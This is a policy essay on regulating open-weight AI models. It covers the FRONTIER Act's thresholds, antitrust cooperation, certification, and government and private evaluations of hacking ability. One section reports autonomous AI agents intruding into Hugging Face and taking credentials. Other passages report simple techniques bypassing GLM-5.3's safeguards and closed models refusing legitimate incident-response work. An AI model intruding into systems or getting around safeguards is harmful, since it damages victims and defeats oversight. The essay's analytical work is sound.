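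Apart from any concern about competitors, Anthropic had a reason to want a judge involved. Its draft would have made it much harder for the government to repeat the June order against two of the company's models. The FRONTIER Act would also protect developers from improvised orders, because federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe only through the act. But the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order that would take effect as soon as the developer received it and could last 45 days, and courts generally could not review it until the Secretary issued a final order.

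That difference matters more for open-weight models. A developer can still withdraw a closed model if a judge takes three weeks to rule on it, but it can't withdraw weights that were posted online during those weeks.

### Choosing a trigger

#### Capability

A rule based on capability would cover the models most able to do harm, whoever made them, but somebody would have to test each model to find out whether the rule applied. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by using training computation, which a developer can estimate before training starts. Under the Act, a model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in California's vetoed SB 1047.

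Computation is becoming a worse measure of capability because better algorithms and distillation let developers build capable models with less of it. The bill would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce to review the threshold every two years and take such improvements into account, but would allow the official only to raise it. If a cheap model with dangerous abilities fell below the threshold, the official could not lower it to cover that model. The companies most likely to build such a model are the leading developers' cheaper rivals, so closed developers have both safety and commercial reasons to want the official to be able to lower the threshold.

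#### Size

The FRONTIER Act adds size tests based on the revenue and AI spending of a company and its affiliates over the previous three years. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. These invented developers show how the tiers would work. All but the first have trained a model above the computing threshold.

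| Invented developer | Three-year revenue | Three-year AI spending | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup with small models | $30 million | $50 million | None |
| Research lab with no product | None | $3 billion | A safety report with each release, and reports of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Open-weight developer that also sells hosting | $400 million | $2 billion | The same, plus a published safety plan, registration and a yearly audit |
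| Leading closed developer | $60 billion | $40 billion | The same, plus a licensed verifier's report at least every six months |

Under the June draft, only the last of these would have counted as large. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post welcoming the revised test, points out that the test covers laboratories with modest revenue and very high spending. It would not cover the research lab in the table, because the bill sets a minimum for both revenue and spending. A developer that gave its models away and earned almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier however much it spent. Meta and Alibaba could not rely on this, since income from their other businesses would count.

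Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) that the bill covered a handful of companies and "not the startups and innovators". The bill's tiers make it a poor way to raise small rivals' costs. If an assessment cost $10 million a year, it would take 0.05 percent of the income of a company earning $20 billion and 10 percent of the income of one earning $100 million, but only the larger company would have to buy one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would almost certainly be in the top tier and have to meet every requirement in the bill.

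A developer's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its model is. A small company might have only hundreds of customers, so a fault in its closed service would affect few people. If it published the model's weights, millions could use them, including people unknown to the company.

#### Openness

The proposals differ on open release. The White House proposal reportedly exempts it. A 2025 bill, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, would bar developers from releasing a covered model, openly or otherwise, unless they took part in an Energy Department testing program. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

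The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models, but it adapts some duties to them. Letting other people copy or modify a model counts as deploying it, so a developer would need a safety report when it published the weights. If it had already been selling the model as a closed service, publishing the weights could count as a "substantial modification" and require a new report. The duty to guard weights against theft covers only weights that are not public.

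The bill also limits the defense that an open release carries little marginal risk. It excludes information that people can find in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model". To use this exclusion, a developer could point to textbooks and websites, but not to an older open-weight model that would give the same answer. This stops developers from using each release to excuse the next, but it also means that a developer might have to answer for a danger that already existed.

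The White House exempted open-weight models partly on the grounds that they were behind the best closed ones. If that is true, a capability threshold would already exclude them. An exemption for openness would change the result only when an open-weight model crosses the threshold, which is when it matters most that nobody can recall the model. The exemption would also let a closed developer avoid a difficult review by publishing its model's weights.

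The argument for exempting open developers from duties they cannot carry out, such as reporting misuse, is stronger. A law could drop those duties for them and keep the test before release. It would also have to deal with people who modify a model. The FRONTIER Act counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a lawyer could read it as covering a startup that makes small changes to a very large downloaded model. SB 1047 avoided this by giving modifiers their own threshold.

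### Letting competitors cooperate

The leading labs have also asked for protection from antitrust law, which normally bars competitors from making agreements that restrict competition. They say they need this protection to cooperate against security threats, including distillation. Earlier in the work on the 2026 defense bill, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Great American AI Act would have extended until 2035 a 2015 law that lets companies share cybersecurity information without antitrust worries.

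An antitrust exemption that went beyond sharing data about attacks could protect agreements that customers pay for, as the truckers' exemption did. A November 30 proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI shows how easily cooperation on safety could broaden. According to The Next Web, they wanted the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Competitors who agree not to sell a better product usually risk an antitrust suit, even if their reason is safety.

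Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. On December 4 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the score misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought it would push labs toward reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. One advantage of perplexity for a rule covering both open and closed models is that anyone who has downloaded the weights can calculate it on a text of their choice, so outsiders could check an open developer's figure more easily than a closed one's.

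An agreement among the leading developers would spare them the expense of racing each other, but it would also let any developer that had not joined, in China or elsewhere, catch up while they waited. A company that expected this would soon want the government to extend the limits to everyone.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, proposes attaching a condition to the companies' exemption. Labs could cooperate on safety and on countering distillation if they promised to release capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The paper argues that businesses choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are too irregular to plan around. Competition among the companies hosting the open-weight models would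 push their price toward the cost of the computing.

Unlike the truckers' exemption, the trade would give the public cheap alternatives to the labs' own products. It would probably burden Anthropic, which has released no open-weight models, more than OpenAI, which has released some. Unless the law defined "capable", a lab could keep its promise by releasing models too weak to compete with the ones it sells. The schedule would also put pressure on evaluators to pass models, because a lab whose model failed would miss its deadline.

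### Certifying weights that nobody can recall

Certifying open-weight models as regulators once certified telephones would require limits, testers and a way to stop people from using whatever failed.

The limits are the hardest part to set, because testers have nothing as easy to measure as a telephone's voltage. The FRONTIER Act names the harms, such as the death of more than 50 people, and requires the largest developers to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It leaves the choice of measurements to the verifiers, who would each propose benchmarks when applying for a license, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this because technical standards written into law would soon be out of date. But two verifiers might reach different conclusions about the same model.

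Open-weight models would also be harder to test than telephones were. Testers would have to remove the safeguards first, and even then they would learn only what the model can do with current techniques.

Most of the FRONTIER Act's checks depend on the developer being able to correct mistakes. A verifier reports every six months, the developer answers within 14 days, and if new information shows that a model is no longer safe enough, the verifier has seven days to report it. This would suit a closed service, but a developer that has published a model's weights can correct only the next version. An order under the Secretary's emergency powers would apply to modified versions of the named model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them. Someone with no connection to the developer who had already downloaded the model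 could keep using it.

The bill tries to keep verifiers honest through licensing. A verifier must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its license if models it approved turn out to be unsafe, unless it had flagged the problem and the developer ignored the warning. In return, people harmed in a catastrophe could not sue the verifier except for willful misconduct. Losing a license is a reasonable penalty for a verifier with many future clients to lose, but it would not undo a mistaken approval of open weights.

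It is also unclear who could do these checks at first. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for them exists yet, so the government should start by doing them itself and gradually hand them over to approved firms. Government testers are more independent of the companies than a verifier that a developer chooses. Their K3 evaluation is also the closest to an independent test of whether the White House exemption was safe, though it covered only one model's hacking ability.

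Enforcement would be weaker than it was for telephones, because a customer with an unregistered telephone still needed the telephone company's network. Cloud companies, model-hosting websites and government agencies could refuse uncertified weights, and most businesses would probably do the same. Criminals and foreign developers could ignore these refusals, so certification would work best on developers that obey American law.

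A law could require developers to wait between selling access to a model and publishing its weights, which would be narrower than a ban and safer than an exemption. Moonshot waited 11 days with K3. The law could require a longer wait for models above a capability threshold, so that government testers could examine each model with its safeguards removed and warn the makers of vulnerable software. The developer could earn money from its hosted service in the meantime, so the delay would cost it less than a ban. Businesses that wanted to run the model on their own machines would have to wait.

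## What independent evidence says about the risk of open release

Making developers wait before they publish a model's weights is justified only if open release adds real danger and defenders can use the extra time. Anthropic and Nvidia have both taken positions on these points that suit their businesses. Government testers and private researchers have now published enough about Chinese open-weight models to check some of the companies' claims.

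### Marginal risk

To measure the marginal risk of a release, researchers would have to estimate the harm people do with the model available and subtract the harm they would have done anyway with search engines, textbooks, older models and closed services. In an invented example, 200 criminals a year try to break into hospital networks, and 5 percent succeed with the tools they already have. Publishing a new model would raise that rate to 8 percent if hospitals did nothing.

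| Invented situation | Break-ins in the first year without the release | Break-ins with it | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals do nothing | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| Hospitals use the model to fix flaws, and 6 percent of attempts succeed | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Hospitals fix more flaws, and 4 percent succeed | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| An older open-weight model already allows 8 percent | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Another developer will publish an equal model in five months | 13.5 | 16 | 2.5 |

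How much risk a release adds depends heavily on the baseline. If three releases in a row each raised the success rate by one point, each would add only two break-ins a year, and every developer could truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they would add six. The FRONTIER Act leaves other AI models out of the comparison to avoid this problem.

The idea became central to the policy debate in 2024. That February, 25 researchers led by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford argued that anyone warning about open models should compare them with existing tools and defenses. They concluded that the research so far was not good enough to measure the marginal risk. Most were academics, but some were from Hugging Face and Meta. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency whose request for comments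 OpenAI had answered that spring, used the same test in a July report. The agency advised against restricting open weights at the time and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence so it could act if the risk grew.

Those conclusions were reasonable for the models of 2024, when OpenAI's test of GPT-4 had found no significant marginal risk in biology. But in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seen since it began tracking that ability in 2023. The question for open release became how soon anyone could download a model with similar abilities.

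### How far behind open-weight models are

UK AISI gave its first public estimate of how far open-weight models lag closed ones in July, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need a decade of experience. They also put the models into a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. They then matched each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counted the months between the two release dates.

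By this method, open-weight models were four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the simulated network weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. A model may also get stuck in one because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

Other testers used different methods and got broadly similar results. CAISI, the American government's testing group, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June. It judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, and its overall ability similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, put the average overall lag at four months in May 2026 (*Open-weight models*), up from about three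 the previous October, when it also measured hacking separately.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Months behind the closed model it matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | About 6 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
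| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

A lag measured in months can hide a large difference in ability when closed models have just jumped ahead, as the joint British and American test of Kimi K3 showed in July. On a benchmark of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best American models did so for 20 flaws on average. In the simulated network, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

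UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, which is the right way to compare what models can do, but criminals cannot buy those versions. For someone whom closed services turn away, the realistic alternative to K3 was GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download. K3 scored 32 percent on the benchmark, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2, and got six steps further into the network. On this evidence, publishing K3 moderately increased attackers' capabilities.

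That finding was soon out of date. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August, and CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported that Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading closed models.

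On December 8, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new model matched Anthropic's June model on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the old ones. It was the first open-weight model to reach that level. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same while the capability anyone can download had risen. In July, K3's weakness had been a good argument against treating its release as an emergency, but by December that argument no longer applied to Moonshot's newest model.

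### What the months are worth

A lag gives defenders a head start. The closed developer, or defenders it trusts, can use the strongest model to look for flaws in important software, and the software's makers can fix them before attackers have an equally strong model. Anthropic tried this with Mythos Preview. It gave selected organizations access in April, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). That is Anthropic's own count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws have been fixed on people's machines.

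The head start protects customers only if the whole repair is finished before the open release. Suppose that defenders need 30 days to find a flaw, its maker needs 60 to write and test a fix, and customers need 90 to install it. With a lag of five months, or about 150 days, customers would be exposed for the last 30 days. Hospitals and small towns often install updates late, so they would be exposed for longer than technology companies. Cutting the installation time to 30 days would protect customers about as well as delaying the open release by two months, without any ban.

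Publishing a security fix can also show attackers where to look. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI tested this using GLM-5.3 and the Firefox browser, whose source code is public. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes its security fixes shortly before they reach users. In an offline experiment, GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out attacks on six Firefox versions in a row before users received the updates. The same approach failed against Chrome at about the same cost. The researchers advise software makers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship, and then to ship them faster.

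The experiment also helped defenders. The researchers reported an unpublished flaw that the attacks had relied on, and Mozilla fixed it in its next release. Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open-weight models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Supporters of open models often cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The company announced on July 16 that it had caught an intruder in its systems that week. The intruder, a system of AI agents working without human direction, had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign that it had tampered with the public models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model.

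Hugging Face's staff first tried to work out what the agents had done by sending the attackers' real commands and code to closed models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face did not name these models at first. Fortune (2026) reported two weeks later that they were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". The investigators finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. The Stack quoted them explaining that this also kept the attackers' data in-house.

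Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." His company's business depends on open models, but the investigators are unlikely to have set out to prove a point, because they tried the closed models first and the refusals happened during a real emergency.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hurt legitimate defenders, and that some defenders need a model they control. It is weaker evidence for releasing the most capable models openly. GLM-5.2 was good enough to read the logs, though it was about four months behind the leading closed models. Hugging Face could still have used it under a rule that held back only stronger models. The closed developers could also have approved Hugging Face's security team in advance for a less restricted version, as Anthropic and OpenAI have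 done for some defenders. But a company would have to apply before it knew it would be attacked, and trust the developer with its logs. In this case the attackers were models belonging to a leading closed developer, which gives a victim good reason not to want to depend on such a company.

The intrusion also weakens the idea that closed weights keep a model under control, because OpenAI's models were closed and one was still unreleased.

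Other companies are building open-weight models specifically for defense. Cisco has released a set of these called Antares that looks for vulnerabilities in code, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' safety practices, considers this overstated. He points out that a hospital cannot adapt within a week, as a ransomware gang can.

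Both are right about part of the problem. A large technology company can scan its own code with the latest open-weight model the day it appears, and will probably fix flaws faster than most attackers can find them. A hospital running old equipment has no one to do that. The same release could make the company safer and the hospital less safe, even if it improved security on average.

### Signs of harm so far

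Nathan Lambert, the researcher who called Anthropic's campaign against distillation regulatory capture, wrote in early October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, that the model had reached the level that made Mythos Preview frightening in April. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked. He thought people who had predicted unprecedented damage from open-weight models were likely to be wrong.

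Within weeks, software makers and researchers disclosed a wave of critical vulnerabilities that people began calling "Black October", and the reported number of hacks rose. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely kept to his view and pointed out that finding a flaw is only one of several steps an attacker must complete. But he admitted that he was nervous about his view and that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive period of repairs. This admission carries more weight from a defender of open models than it would from Anthropic.

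Black October does not settle the question for either side. Defenders often find disclosed vulnerabilities first, so a surge in disclosures may mean that the head start is working. Lambert does not say how many of the attacks involved an open-weight model, and investigators may rarely be able to tell. OpenAI could look up what its own models had done to Hugging Face, but an attacker who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves no such records with the developer. A low count of attacks traced to open-weight models would therefore not prove that few attacks used them.

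The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts with the backing of over 30 countries, also considered it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, had supported California's SB 1047, so he had no obvious reason to understate the danger.

Independent evidence supports much of the case against releasing the most capable weights. Open-weight models can now carry out attacks on weakly defended networks in simulations, their safeguards do little to prevent this, and they trail the leading closed models by about half a year. The evidence doesn't yet show that open release has caused more harm than it prevented, nor does it prove that open release is safe.

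### Why biology is a separate question

The argument about head starts depends on defenders being able to copy a fix onto millions of machines. Nobody can update people's immune systems that way, which is why Amodei treated biology as the harder case for open release. A six-month lag might be long enough to repair a browser several times but too short to protect a population from a new disease.

Attackers face other obstacles in biology, though. A hacker can run an attack from a laptop and retry within minutes if it fails. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, which a model does not supply just by answering questions well. They also lose time with each failure. The marginal risk that matters is how much a capable model helps a beginner overcome these obstacles, and testers can measure it only by comparing people who have the model with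 similar people who don't.

The public evidence on open-weight models is much thinner here. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. This shows that GLM-5.2 would answer more of the questions, but not whether its answers would help anyone more than a library could. The published British and American results for K3 covered only hacking, and AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its estimates of the lag.

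According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several closed developers added safeguards to their models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological or chemical weapons. This is a weak standard, since a company could meet it without having found any danger. But if the same doubt applies to an open-weight model of similar ability a few months later, that model will not have the added safeguards.

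Mistakes about risk are also harder to notice in biology than in hacking. In the invented hospital example, a tester who underestimated the marginal risk would soon see more break-ins and could correct the estimate. A biological attack might happen once in decades, so years without one would be weak evidence that the estimate was right. It makes sense to ask for more evidence of safety on biological abilities than on hacking abilities before an open release, and to test the two separately, so that a developer whose model is only good at finding bugs does not face the stricter standard.

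### Making released weights safer

Once people have a model's weights, they can remove its safeguards, so some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of open models from the start. In 2025 the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered dangerous biology out of the data they used to train a set of models. These models did as well as others on unrelated tasks, and they resisted attempts to teach them the missing material more than ten times better than models protected by earlier methods.

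The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with the question. The result also may not carry over to the largest models, since the filtered models had 6.9 billion parameters and K3 has 2.8 trillion, about 400 times as many. EleutherAI had joined Mozilla's 2024 letter on openness and had a reason to hope the method would work. Its partner, the British institute, has warned that open release creates an irreversible risk, so the two sponsors did not share a bias.

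Hacking may be harder to filter out than biology because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot made the first prominent attempt to filter it out of a leading model. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company cut hacking material from the training data before publishing the model's weights. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check this at the October launch because Moonshot had not yet released the weights.

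AISI's December results are the first independent check on Moonshot's trimming of K3.1 Pro, and they are not encouraging. The trimmed model still matched Mythos 5 on the three simulated networks. However, Moonshot had tried to weaken the model's ability to write working exploits, and the networks test whether a model can carry out a long attack from start to finish. AISI also had no untrimmed version for comparison, so the trimming may have reduced the model's ability, but by less than the rest of its training increased it. Moonshot could settle this by letting a government tester run both versions.

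Z.ai warned in August that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's researchers reported in September that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests, but did not get past Claude's. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had an interest in discrediting its model. But the results of Ament and colleagues, who sell neither model, are consistent with Anthropic's finding about GLM-5.3. It refused nothing during their Firefox experiments, which they had described to it as a security exercise. The two weeks of extra work evidently did not stop the kind of misuse that Z.ai had warned about.

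### What the testers depend on

None of these testers sells a model, but some of them depend on companies that do. A government institute can test a closed model at full strength only if the developer provides a version with the safeguards turned off, and a developer that disliked the results could make the next test harder to arrange. AISI has signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and the UK government describes its testing as a close collaboration in which companies use the findings to improve their safeguards. This arrangement probably makes closed models safer, but it also means that AISI works more closely with the firms that would gain from limits on open-weight models than with the Chinese firms that would lose.

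Funding and institutional ties raise similar questions. Irregular works for AI developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both cited its tests in their safety reports. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch AI built. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export blacklist that officials have considered using against Chinese developers. It might therefore find it easier to publish bad news about a Chinese model than good news. In CAISI's favor, its July finding that K3 was well behind the American models did not support the officials who wanted restrictions at the time.

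The agreement between testers is reassuring because they do not all depend on closed developers in the same way. If AISI had exaggerated the abilities of open-weight models in order to please closed developers, Epoch AI's separate index should have shown a longer lag. Its estimate was slightly longer, at six to seven months compared with AISI's four to seven, but the choice of tests and models could explain a difference that small.

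Open weights make this kind of check much easier. For *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular ran its own copy of K3, so it did not need Moonshot's continuing cooperation. Before the weights were released, British and American testers had to evaluate K3 through a hosted service, and the hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run. AISI also uses open-weight models for safety research that requires looking inside a model. Anyone with enough hardware can repeat a published test on K3.1 Pro to check AISI's result, but they would need Anthropic's permission to do the same with an unrestricted Mythos 5.
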